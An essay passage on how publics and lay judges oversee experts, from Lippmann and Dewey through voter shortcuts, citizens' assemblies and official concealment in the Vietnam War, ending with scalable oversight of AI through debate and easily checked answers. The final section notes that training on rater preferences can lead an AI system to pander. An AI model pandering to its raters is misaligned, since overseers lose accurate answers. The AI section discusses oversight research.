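That left the question of what the public should do when insiders quarrel or fail. Lippmann (1925), in *The Phantom Public*, answered that the public cannot judge the merits of most disputes and should stop trying. It can only throw its weight behind one of the people who are in a position to act. To do this sensibly it needs signs that busy people can read without understanding the problem, and he proposed several:

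| What the public has to decide | What it should look for |
|---|---|
| Who is arguing for his own benefit? | What rivals reveal about one another in open debate |
| Was someone right to break a rule? | Whether he first sought the consent of the people it affects |
| Is a rule failing? | Protest by large groups, or frequent disobedience |
| Whom to back in a confused dispute? | Which side refuses to submit its whole claim to an inquiry and accept the result |
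| Is a proposed new rule worth supporting? | Whether it says how to settle its meaning, how to amend it by consent, and how much notice an amendment needs |
| Who should govern? | Whether problems are easing or getting worse under the party in power |

Debate comes first because every interest group calls itself the public. A listener may be unable to tell whose argument is better, but the advocates have every reason to expose one another as partisans. The listener may still side with one of them, but he will know that he is taking a side.

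Under the test of consent, an official who breaks a rule in an emergency may deserve thanks, but not if he had time to ask and chose not to because he thought he knew best. Lippmann admitted that people have sometimes come to admire a change forced on them, but he kept the test because without it anyone could make his own rules.

To decide whether a protest matters, the public has to know whether its leaders speak for their followers. Lippmann's rule of thumb was to accept the official leader until the members remove him. If the miners' union takes a position, employers cannot claim to know better than the union what its members want. If the members are in revolt or an election is close, a long-term settlement should wait.

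Lippmann called inquiry the most generally useful test. In *Public Opinion* he had imagined how it might work in a steel strike. The head of the steel company says his men are well paid, and the union leader says they are exploited. A neutral chairman asks for the wage tables, compares them with official figures for the cost of living, and finds that two groups of workers earn less than a living wage. The company says that higher wages would ruin it but refuses to open its books, so the chairman publishes the wage figures and announces that the company will not give its reasons. A newspaper reader who knows nothing about steel now has some basis for judging the dispute. A party may object to a particular tribunal, Lippmann added, but it must then propose another.

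Lippmann's test of which side refuses an inquiry would have given the right answer after the sea battle of Arginusae. The generals' defenders asked for separate trials with time for both sides, and the accusers shouted them down. Even an Athenian who had never been to sea could have noticed that the accusers were afraid of a hearing. The test would not have helped anyone decide whether Nicias should abandon the siege of Syracuse, because nobody there was refusing an inquiry. Lippmann advised the public to stay neutral in such cases, since he thought it should step in only where it has a test it can use.

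Lippmann's signs are easier to fake than he allowed. The Qianlong emperor's government submitted to an inquiry when it let Yin Zhuangtu inspect the provincial treasuries, but his escort gave officials time to refill them. The bigger weakness is that Lippmann took a lack of protest as a sign that a rule has consent, which makes a dictatorship with an efficient police force look much like a contented country. Yet he also noted that the American South kept black citizens from voting by force. He accepted that the public does not challenge even absolute power if it reigns "without provoking a crisis", and said that somebody else must challenge it first.

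Lippmann also thought the finer tests stop working when the public numbers in the millions and the issues are entangled. The public can then only choose between the party in power and its rivals. This was one reason he wanted the people directly concerned to settle as many matters as possible among themselves.

### Where the shoe pinches

The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both books for *The New Republic*. He called the first "the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned" (quoted in Markay 2007). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis and gave his own answer in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927).

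Dewey compared the citizen to a man in tight shoes. The shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend them, but the wearer knows best that they pinch, and where. Aristotle had similarly argued that a dinner guest judges a meal better than the cook does. Dewey also argued that experts who stop listening to citizens lose part of their expertise. They become a class with "private interests and private knowledge", and he thought private knowledge of what a society needs was hardly knowledge. By this argument, Lippmann's experts could have every figure on wages and might still not know what was making the workers miserable.

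Dewey thought voting brings to light troubles that no official had thought to measure, because politicians who need a majority must first consult people, argue with them and change their plans to win some of them over. He also thought it easy to exaggerate how much ability citizens need to judge public questions. They need only judge what other people's findings mean for their own affairs, without carrying out the investigations themselves. That ability grows with the knowledge in circulation, so that a mechanic of the 1920s, for example, could talk about amperes when Isaac Newton could not.

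Dewey wanted social scientists to study public problems continuously and publish the results in a form that people would want to read. He wanted officials to treat each policy as an experiment and revise it when the results came in. Citizens would then talk the findings over face to face in their local communities. Industry had broken up these communities, and Dewey was much vaguer about how to rebuild them. He said their prospects were outside the scope of his discussion.

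Lippmann and Dewey both wanted more inquiry and more publicity, but they disagreed about what keeps people from using the information. Lippmann blamed a lack of time and interest. He pointed out that the railways already published their accounts and hardly anyone read them. He thought that a citizen who could listen in on every government office by radio would probably tune in to the Prince of Wales instead. Dewey replied that nobody could know how well people would judge until good information replaced secrecy and propaganda. That was a fair point in 1927, but it also meant that no failure by actual voters could count against his view.

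### The debate that later readers made

Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, argues that the debate between the two men is mostly an invention of the 1980s and 1990s. Lippmann never replied to Dewey, whose reviews were favourable. In the second, Dewey called *The Phantom Public* "a statement of faith in a pruned and temperate democratic theory". Many accounts nevertheless present them as opponents, with Dewey defending democracy and Lippmann proposing government by experts. Catalán, for example, in *Dos reseñas de John Dewey sobre Walter Lippmann*, introduces a Spanish translation of the reviews by saying that Lippmann wanted the people to keep their hands off democratic government.

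Schudson traces the story largely to the media scholar James Carey, who wrote in 1987 that Lippmann wanted a "new order of samurai" to mould the public mind. Schudson could not find the phrase in Lippmann's writing. Lippmann's experts would describe the world to elected officials, who would make the decisions, and voters could still vote the officials out. Lippmann feared that politicians would otherwise hear only from party bosses and lobbyists. Schudson suspects that Carey and others were looking for an explanation of Ronald Reagan's America, and found it in the loss of a public that had once talked things over.

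Schudson is right about the experts, but he goes too far in defending Lippmann on one point. He attributes the description of the public as "necessarily ignorant, usually irrelevant, and often meddlesome" to critics whom Lippmann was attacking. Lippmann himself uses nearly the same words about the outsider, "because he is trying to navigate the ship from dry land". He did reject the critics' belief that the few are born better than the many. Schudson also concedes that Lippmann had too much faith in experts. Officials who receive honest facts in private can still ignore them, and voters who never see the facts will not know.

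### Knowing who is against it

In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival proposals to reform insurance, mostly car insurance. The texts were long and technical, and the industry spent more than $60 million on the campaign. Arthur Lupia interviewed 339 voters as they left polling stations in Los Angeles County. He asked how they had voted, what they knew about the details of each proposal, and whether they knew which ones the insurance companies supported.

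Lupia reported in 1994 that voters who knew few details of the insurance proposals but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted differently. The only proposal to pass was one that insurers had fought and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had backed. Voters had identified an interested party and could use its position as a guide, which is what Lippmann hoped open debate would allow.

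People who knew where the insurers stood may also have differed from other voters in ways that affected their votes, such as education. And a shortcut that makes people vote like the well informed helps only if the well informed judge well. Larry Bartels found in 1996 that shortcuts do not fully make up for voters' lack of information in presidential elections. He used surveys from six elections to estimate how each voter would have chosen if fully informed. The average voter's probability of supporting a given candidate differed from that estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across voters, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate.

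In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set out when a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more. The listener must correctly believe that the speaker has the knowledge and has a reason to tell the truth. That reason can be a shared interest or, without one, a penalty for lying, a good chance that someone will check the claim, or having to give something up to make it. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by having people predict hidden coin tosses on the advice of someone who might have seen the coin. People mostly ignored the advice when the adviser earned money from wrong predictions, but began to follow it once there was a large enough penalty for lying or a good enough chance of exposure.

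Suppose a lobbyist gains 10 if the public believes a lie, and loses 40 in fines and reputation if a journalist exposes it. If the chance of exposure is v, the lie is worth 10(1 − v) − 40v on average, or 10 − 50v, so it is no longer worth telling once v reaches 0.2. If he would lose only 10, v has to reach 0.5. If nobody outside can check, v is zero and no penalty will deter him. An official with secret information is often in that position, which is why access to papers mattered so much in Lippmann's plan for the bureaus.

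### Sharks in New Jersey

Lippmann's last test, backing the party in power when things go well and its rivals when they go badly, works only if voters can tell bad government from bad luck. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that they cannot. Their most famous example comes from July 1916, when sharks killed four people off New Jersey and ruined the season for beach resorts. President Woodrow Wilson could not have prevented the attacks. Achen and Bartels compared his vote in each county that November with his vote there in 1912, and estimated that he lost about three percentage points in the beach counties.

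Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall disputed this in 2018. They collected every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they made the comparison in other reasonable ways. When they ran the same analysis on states and years without shark attacks, they found "effects" of that size often enough that chance could explain the original. Achen and Bartels replied that most attacks are isolated and do no harm to local business, so nobody should expect them to affect votes.

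Fowler and Hall make the stronger case about sharks, because about twenty counties in one election are too few to support much of a conclusion. Other evidence for the wider claim is stronger. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about fifteen dollars of later damage. Prevented damage is harder for voters to see than relief. On the other side, John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that voters punish presidents slightly for severe weather but much more for refusing a governor's request for help.

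Judging officials only by whether times are good is a crude test, but it can still help voters. Suppose half of all officials are able, and that times are good under 70 per cent of able officials and 40 per cent of poor ones. If voters keep only those who govern in good times, 64 per cent of the officials they keep will be able. If luck matters more, so that the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, the share falls to 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if voters chose at random. Voters do better when somebody tells them how far the official was responsible for the results, as the radio stations did in Brazil.

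### Giving some of the public more time

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, have made it easier to test Dewey's claim that people would judge well with good information and a chance to talk. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then bring participants together for a few days to read briefing papers checked by rival advocates, discuss them in small groups and question experts. Participants then answer the same survey again.

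Eight Texas electricity companies used the method between 1996 and 1998, when state rules required them to consult customers about future power supplies. On average, the share of participants willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The companies invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state set a target for renewables. Planning an electricity supply is highly technical, but the customers had to judge only what they were willing to pay for, as Dewey's shoe wearer judges only whether and where the shoe pinches.

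In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend of discussion and surveyed a comparison group who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart. The share of Republicans who wanted to make unauthorised immigrants leave the country before applying to return fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A year later the participants followed politics more closely than the comparison group and had voted differently. In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025), Fishkin argues from results like these that societies should hold such discussions on a much larger scale, including in schools and online with automated moderators.

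These studies are good evidence that ordinary people will work through difficult material and change their minds, but weaker evidence that their new opinions are better, since there is usually no right answer to compare them with. People who give up a weekend to discuss policy may also be unusually open to persuasion. Whoever chooses the briefing papers and the experts has a good deal of influence too. A committee with members from both sides normally approves the papers, but participants can't easily tell what it left out.

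Citizens' assemblies work in a similar way but last for months and end in recommendations. What happens next depends on everyone who did not attend:

| Assembly | Members | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160, plus a chair | A new voting system, by 146 votes to 7 | 57.7% of voters agreed in 2005, but the law required 60% |
| Ireland, 2016–17 | 99, plus a chair | Legal abortion | 66.4% voted in 2018 to lift the constitutional ban |
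| France, 2019–20 | 150 | 149 climate measures | Parliament weakened or dropped many; members gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10 |
| Ireland, 2020–21 | 99, plus a chair | New constitutional wording on the family and care | Voters rejected the government's versions in 2024, by 67.7% and 73.9% |

The second Irish assembly is hard to interpret because the government changed the assembly's wording on care. In British Columbia, Fred Cutler and colleagues found that many voters knew little about the new system, and that those who knew ordinary citizens had designed it were more likely to support it. These voters used the assembly as a shortcut, much as the voters Lupia studied had used the insurers. They trusted people like themselves who had taken the time to learn, which satisfies Lupia and McCubbins's conditions better than trusting a minister does.

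Members of an assembly become insiders on one subject for a few months, so its successes do not refute Lippmann's point about outsiders. Nearly all assemblies have advised on future policy and seldom examined what officials had already done, and governments can usually ignore them. In the German-speaking community of Belgium, however, a permanent council of 24 citizens, most of them former assembly members, has chosen the subjects for new assemblies and followed up their recommendations since 2019. The regional parliament has to debate each recommendation and give reasons if it rejects one, though the council cannot punish it for giving bad reasons.

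## Vietnam: deference to experts and the escalation of the war

President John F. Kennedy's government, which took office in 1961, was full of the kind of insiders Lippmann had described, able people who worked on a problem every day. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had just become president of the Ford Motor Company when Kennedy chose him. He hired young analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to apply economics and computing to military planning. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had become a dean at Harvard at 34. Under Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, these men took the United States into a war in Vietnam that killed about 58,000 Americans. The Vietnamese government later estimated that more than three million people died between 1954 and 1975.

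The Geneva Accords of 1954 split Vietnam between a communist north and a south that came to depend on American support. Communist insurgents in the south, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, were trying to overthrow its government. In late 1961 Kennedy's advisers urged him to send several thousand troops. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned him that he would have 300,000 men in the rice paddies within five years. Ball recalled in an interview held by Columbia University that Kennedy called him "crazier than hell". Kennedy sent military advisers instead of combat units, and about 16,000 were there when he died in November 1963. By the end of 1966 the United States had about 385,000 troops in Vietnam.

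### What Congress did not know

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, at night and in bad weather. Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam and asked Congress for authority to "take all necessary measures" against further aggression. His officials had drafted such a resolution months earlier.

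The *Maddox* had been eavesdropping on North Vietnam to help South Vietnamese commandos raid it, as DocsTeach's *Tonkin Resolution* explains, but the public did not know this. McNamara told senators in a closed hearing that the navy had played no part in any such raids and knew of none. The commander at the scene had cabled within hours that he doubted many of the torpedo reports. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later went through the agency's records. His *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* concluded that the second attack never happened and that the agency had presented its intercepts in a way that hid this from the government. A colleague's reply, NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), finds his argument about the attack convincing but disputes that the agency misled anyone.

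The House passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution by 416 votes to 0 after 40 minutes of debate, and the Senate passed it by 88 to 2, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. One senator proposed an amendment saying that Congress did not want the United States to take a direct part in the war. William Fulbright, who was steering the resolution through the Senate, called the amendment unobjectionable but refused it because it would cause delay (Vassar College's *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964*). Members did not need to understand naval warfare to ask what the *Maddox* had been doing in the gulf, but an election was three months away and few of them wanted to look soft on communism.

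By then officials had reason to doubt that bombing North Vietnam would work. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran the Sigma war games, in which senior officials and officers played the two sides. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the games repeatedly ended in a long and costly war that bombing could not win. General Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team in a game held in the late summer of 1964. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that his team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

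Ball cited the game in arguing against air strikes. Bundy, McNamara and the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, dismissed the games. McNamara did so because he thought they gave too much weight to emotion and too little to calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson, the official who ran the wider study that included the 1964 game, thought the president had probably read them. He also admitted that his committee had found no better way to save South Vietnam. Voters did not know about the game, and President Johnson was promising them that he would not send Americans to fight an Asian war.

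### The troop decisions of 1965

Johnson won the election by a landslide. On 17 February 1965 his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, sent him a private memorandum arguing that Johnson would never have a politically safer year to get out of Vietnam. Johnson shut him out of decisions on the war for the rest of the year, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Sustained bombing began in March, and marines landed to guard an air base. On 1 April Johnson allowed the marines to go on the offensive. Under the written order, officials were to avoid publicity and make it look as though nothing had changed.

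In June the American commander, General William Westmoreland, asked for a force of 44 battalions. Ball argued against this in a memorandum of 1 July, reproduced in DocsTeach's *“Compromise Solution for South Vietnam” Presented to the President* (1965). He told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory "no matter how many hundred thousand white, foreign troops we deploy". He wanted to hold the force at 72,000 men and negotiate.

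Johnson let Ball argue his case to the other advisers and then sided with the others. On 28 July he announced that the force would rise from 75,000 to 125,000, and said that this implied no change of policy. He had already accepted a plan for about 175,000 by the end of the year. McNamara had advised him to call up the reserves, which would have meant a debate in Congress, but Johnson refused.

Most Americans supported President Johnson on Vietnam. In a Gallup poll in August 1965, 61 per cent said that sending troops had not been a mistake and 24 per cent said that it had. In May of that year Congress had voted $700 million for the war, by 408 to 7 in the House and 88 to 3 in the Senate. These majorities knew that the country was going to war, though not how many troops the government expected to need or how poor some officials thought the odds were.

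### Doubts in public and in private

Fulbright came to believe that the government had deceived him over the Gulf of Tonkin. In February 1966 his Senate committee held televised hearings on the war. George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing Soviet power, testified that Vietnam was not important enough to justify the war. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, defended it. Viewers could watch experts contradict one another, as Lippmann had wanted. Approval of Johnson's handling of the war fell from 63 to 49 per cent within a month. The Senate still rejected a motion to repeal the Tonkin resolution on 1 March, by 92 votes to 5.

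Lippmann had also turned against the war by then. He was the country's most respected columnist, and Johnson and Bundy courted him with private talks. According to his biographer, Ronald Steel, he thought in the spring of 1965 that he had moved them towards a negotiated settlement. When Johnson kept sending troops, Lippmann decided that they had misled him about Johnson's intentions, and he attacked the war in his column until he stopped writing it in 1967.

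McNamara hid his doubts from the public for longer. Taubman and Taubman (2025) write in *Excerpt from 'McNamara at War'* that he stopped believing in a military victory as early as 1965, the year he pressed Johnson to send the troops. In Stanford Report's *Examining Robert McNamara's double life* (2025), Philip Taubman draws partly on the secret diary of John McNaughton, McNamara's closest adviser on Vietnam. In April 1966 McNamara told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it".

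*The Fog of McNamara*, Logevall's (2026) review of the biography, recounts how protesting students surrounded McNamara at Harvard that November. In a private session the same day, McNamara told professors that he did not know of one square mile of Vietnam that the Americans had pacified, but he kept predicting success in public.

In May 1967 McNamara wrote to Johnson that the sight of a superpower killing or seriously injuring a thousand civilians a week was "not a pretty one". He pushed for less bombing and for talks, but never told the president to withdraw from Vietnam. In November Johnson moved him to the World Bank. McNamara later explained that he had stayed in office out of loyalty to the president. Taubman adds that McNamara feared the spread of communism and thought his resignation would encourage North Vietnam. The Taubmans' evidence for his private views is strong because some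 of it comes from people who recorded his words at the time.

### Numbers that outsiders could not check

The war had no front line, so the generals could not show progress on a map. They aimed instead for a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. The army therefore counted bodies, and commanders knew that their superiors judged them by the count. Dead farmers were hard to tell from dead guerrillas. In 1970 army lawyers found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules protecting civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed fellow generals after the war, 61 per cent said that units had often inflated their counts.

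The estimates of enemy strength were also unreliable. In 1967 analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) argued that the enemy had about twice as many people under arms as the army admitted. Westmoreland's staff kept their total below 300,000 by leaving out the part-time village militia, and that September the CIA's leaders gave in and accepted the lower count. In November Westmoreland flew home and told reporters that the end was coming into view.

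The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, measured control of the countryside. American advisers graded each hamlet from A, very secure, to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so a contractor designed a computer version of the system. Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed that version from tapes and papers in government archives in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*. Advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and the computer grouped most of the answers into 19 topics. For each topic it estimated how likely the hamlet was to belong in each of the five grades, gave five points for an A and one for an E, and rounded the average to a whole number.

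Suppose the answers on one topic gave a hamlet a 55 per cent chance of being an A, 39 per cent of being a B and 6 per cent of being a C. Its average would be 4.49, which the computer would round to 4. With chances of 56, 38 and 6 per cent, the average would be 4.50 and round to 5. The computer then combined the rounded scores into one grade for the hamlet, which was all that military planners saw. The probabilities came from a survey of officers, who disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the extreme answers and averaged the rest.

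The air force used the grade, among other things, to decide where to bomb. Hamlets just above and just below a cut-off were nearly alike, but planes were more likely to bomb the ones just below. Dell and Querubin used this as something close to an experiment, comparing the two groups to separate the effect of the bombing from the planners' choice of places where the insurgents were already strong. As a check, they looked at a trial period in 1969, when the computer worked out the scores but nobody passed them on, and found no difference between the groups.

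They estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| The village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | Up 27 percentage points (average 38%) |
| The Viet Cong's political branch was active | Up 25 points |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | Up 9 points |
| The local government collected taxes | Down 25 points |

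Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made more bombing likely. Some of the outcomes come from the same advisers' reports as the grades, but opinion surveys and separate military records show the same pattern. The estimates apply to hamlets that planes hit because of a low grade, and are weak evidence about strikes on targets that planners knew well. The data start in 1969, so nobody could have used them in 1965, but from 1969 on the government had what it needed to test its own theory of bombing. Robert Komer, who had run the pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that full use of the data might have to wait for academics.

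### The senior advisers change sides

Johnson occasionally consulted a group of retired generals and former officials known as the Wise Men. On 1 November 1967 Wheeler and George Carver, a CIA official, told them there had been very great progress since 1965. Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy as national security adviser, was pleased and reported "no sentiment for our pulling out of Vietnam" in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*. He also noted that almost everything in the briefings could have gone straight to the press. Because the group had heard the public version of the war, Johnson could learn very little from its support.

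On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. They suffered huge losses and held almost nothing, but Americans had just heard that the end of the war was in view. The generals asked for 206,000 more men. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1968), Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state and one of the Wise Men, proposed a new factual study of the past year.

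The Wise Men met again on 25 March. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* records an exchange from that evening as Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, remembered it. General William DePuy said the enemy had lost 80,000 dead since Tet and had perhaps 230,000 or 240,000 regular soldiers left. Arthur Goldberg, ambassador to the United Nations and a lawyer by training, could check this account with simple arithmetic because DePuy had to answer his questions. He asked how many men were wounded for each one killed, and DePuy said three, as a conservative estimate. Goldberg calculated that this meant 320,000 dead and wounded, and asked, "Who the hell is there left for us to be fighting?"

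Philip Habib, a State Department official, then told them that a military victory was out of reach. The next day Bundy summed up for the group. Most members now agreed with Acheson that the United States could not achieve its aims in the time left and should begin to disengage. Generals Omar Bradley and Maxwell Taylor and the diplomat Robert Murphy disagreed. Johnson said he wanted to hear the briefers for himself, because their account seemed "different from what I have been getting top-side". On 31 March he stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam, offered talks and announced that he would not run again.

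The briefings had changed, and so had public opinion. Acheson himself said that public reaction limited the time left. The Wise Men's advice to Johnson partly reflected what voters had begun to tell him.

### Why they went in

In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam blamed the escalation on the arrogance of clever men who knew little about Vietnam. Accusations of communist sympathies in the early 1950s had driven out many of the State Department's best experts on Asia, and he thought the newcomers mistook cleverness for knowledge. McNamara's reaction to the war games fits his description. But Ball and many intelligence analysts were experts too, and they had got the most important forecast right.

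The psychologist Irving Janis offered another explanation in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He defined groupthink as the tendency of a close-knit group to want agreement so much that its members stop weighing alternatives, keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who dissents. Humphrey's exclusion and McNamara's silence look like examples. However, Johnson let Ball dissent for years, and several of Johnson's advisers were privately gloomy, whereas groupthink should make people overconfident.

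H. R. McMaster, then an army officer, put much of the blame on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). In March 1965 the army's chief of staff thought that winning might take 500,000 men and five years. The chiefs doubted that President Johnson's gradual approach would work, but they accepted it, hoping to get more force approved later, and did not give Congress their real estimates. Unlike the Athenian generals, they risked only their careers. McMaster's charge is well supported for 1965. But the chiefs wanted a bigger war, so if they had been franker, the war might have escalated sooner rather than ended sooner.

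Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that officials mostly knew how poor the odds of success were. They held that each president did the least he thought necessary to avoid losing, because he feared the political consequences of a communist victory more than those of a stalemate. Gelb had directed the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that McNamara ordered in 1967, and its documents support the argument. In February 1965 Bundy told Johnson that bombing would be worth it even if it failed, because it would answer the charge that they had not done all they could. In March McNaughton wrote that 70 per cent of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat and only 10 per cent was to give the South Vietnamese a better life. That November McNamara warned that a thousand Americans a month might be dying by early 1967, with even odds that the war would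 still be undecided.

The Pentagon Papers are an imperfect record, because Gelb's team could not use the White House files and some officials may have written memoranda to protect themselves. Rostow and Westmoreland also seem to have been sincerely optimistic. But Gelb and Betts have the best case on the decisions of 1965.

If they are right, concealment contributed more to the failure than expertise did. Voters did not need to be experts to judge whether avoiding a defeat was worth a thousand American deaths a month for an even chance of making no progress. The secret forecasts raised that question, but Johnson kept it from voters. Deference made the concealment easy, since Congress had the power to demand answers but the House spent only 40 minutes on the matter.

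An honest account in 1965 might not have stopped the war. Most Americans wanted to keep South Vietnam from the communists, and many would have preferred to hit the North harder. Johnson feared they would punish him for losing South Vietnam, so his decision to escalate was partly pandering. But he had just won a landslide, and Humphrey had told him 1965 was the year to take that risk.

### How the check finally came

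Gallup kept asking whether sending troops had been a mistake, and opinion changed as the dead came home:

| Poll | A mistake | Not a mistake | American deaths that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1965 | 24% | 61% | about 1,900 |
| October 1967 | 47% | 44% | about 11,400 |
| August 1968 | 53% | 35% | about 16,900 |
| May 1971 | 61% | 28% | about 2,400 |

The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that support for the Vietnam War had fallen by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold, and that support for the Korean War had followed the same pattern. The government could not hide American deaths from the public, although it could mislead people about conditions in the hamlets.

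This was a slow and imprecise check. More than a third of the Americans who died in Vietnam did so after 1968, by which time a majority thought the war was a mistake. Those who thought so disagreed about what to do next. In March 1968 the antiwar senator Eugene McCarthy nearly beat Johnson in the New Hampshire primary. A survey found that among McCarthy's voters, those who thought Johnson was not tough enough on North Vietnam outnumbered those who wanted to withdraw by nearly three to two. A president could learn from an election that voters thought he was failing, but not what they wanted him to do instead.

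In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the Pentagon Papers, gave them to the *New York Times*, which began to publish them on 13 June. President Richard Nixon's government went to court to stop publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that the government had not justified a ban. The ruling protects newspapers that already have a secret document, but it gives nobody the right to see one. Ellsberg faced a long prison sentence until a judge threw out the case against him in 1973 because of the government's misconduct. The papers stopped in 1968, so readers learned how two earlier presidents had misled them but not what Nixon was keeping secret.

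Congress repealed the Tonkin resolution in January 1971, but Nixon claimed he did not need it. In 1973, after the last American troops had left Vietnam, Congress cut off the money for fighting in Indochina from 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia ended that day. The Roman Senate had checked its consuls in a similar way, by refusing to supply them.

That November Congress also passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities has to report to Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves the operation, withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer. Presidents have found ways around it. Bill Clinton's air war over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days without explicit approval from Congress, and an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress. In 2011 Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya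 did not amount to "hostilities". Donald Trump's lawyers said the same in 2025 about strikes on boats that the government accused of carrying drugs, arguing that the crews could not endanger American forces.

Congress can still vote to end an operation, but the president can veto the measure, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means winning over many members of the president's own party. Congress reached that majority in 1973, when the Watergate scandal had badly weakened President Nixon. Many members also prefer not to vote, since a vote makes them answerable if the war goes badly, as Fulbright found after 1964.

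## Overseeing AI systems that reason better than their overseers

In 1968 Arthur Goldberg caught out a general with simple arithmetic, but people who oversee AI systems can't always rely on such a simple check. Developers train these systems partly by having people rate their answers, then adjusting the systems to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) warned in *AI safety via debate* that it can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight.

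The raters are lay judges, and the gap between their knowledge and the models' widens as the models improve. Bendor and Swistak proved that some amateurs have to judge some specialists in any modern government. A government can usually consult another specialist, but if AI systems come to outdo people in every field, no person will have the expertise to fill that role.

### Answers that are easy to check

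Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If you look for the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the prime numbers, you succeed on the twenty-third try. To check the answer, you multiply 83 by 97.

AI systems have already produced much harder answers of this kind. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in space. Near each point, such a rule stretches or shrinks space by some factor. The conjecture was that if this factor is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial rule can undo the move, so no two points can land in the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample in July 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

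The mathematician John Baez (2026) set out the check in a few lines. The factor is −2 everywhere, yet the rule sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A computer can confirm the factor, and anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm by hand where the three points go. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

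Most advice is harder to check. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system whether to raise the pension age. The effects will take decades to appear, but the person rating the answer has to score it the same day. Officials have a reason to pander when people judge them before seeing the results. An AI system can learn to pander without intending to, because if raters prefer answers that agree with them, training makes such answers more common.

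### Two systems and one judge

Irving and his colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a weaker judge. Each system answers a question, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each system gets better at exposing the other's mistakes. Plato thought that a lay jury would ruin medicine if it audited doctors. Debate is meant to make such a jury work, on the assumption that lying well is harder than exposing a lie.

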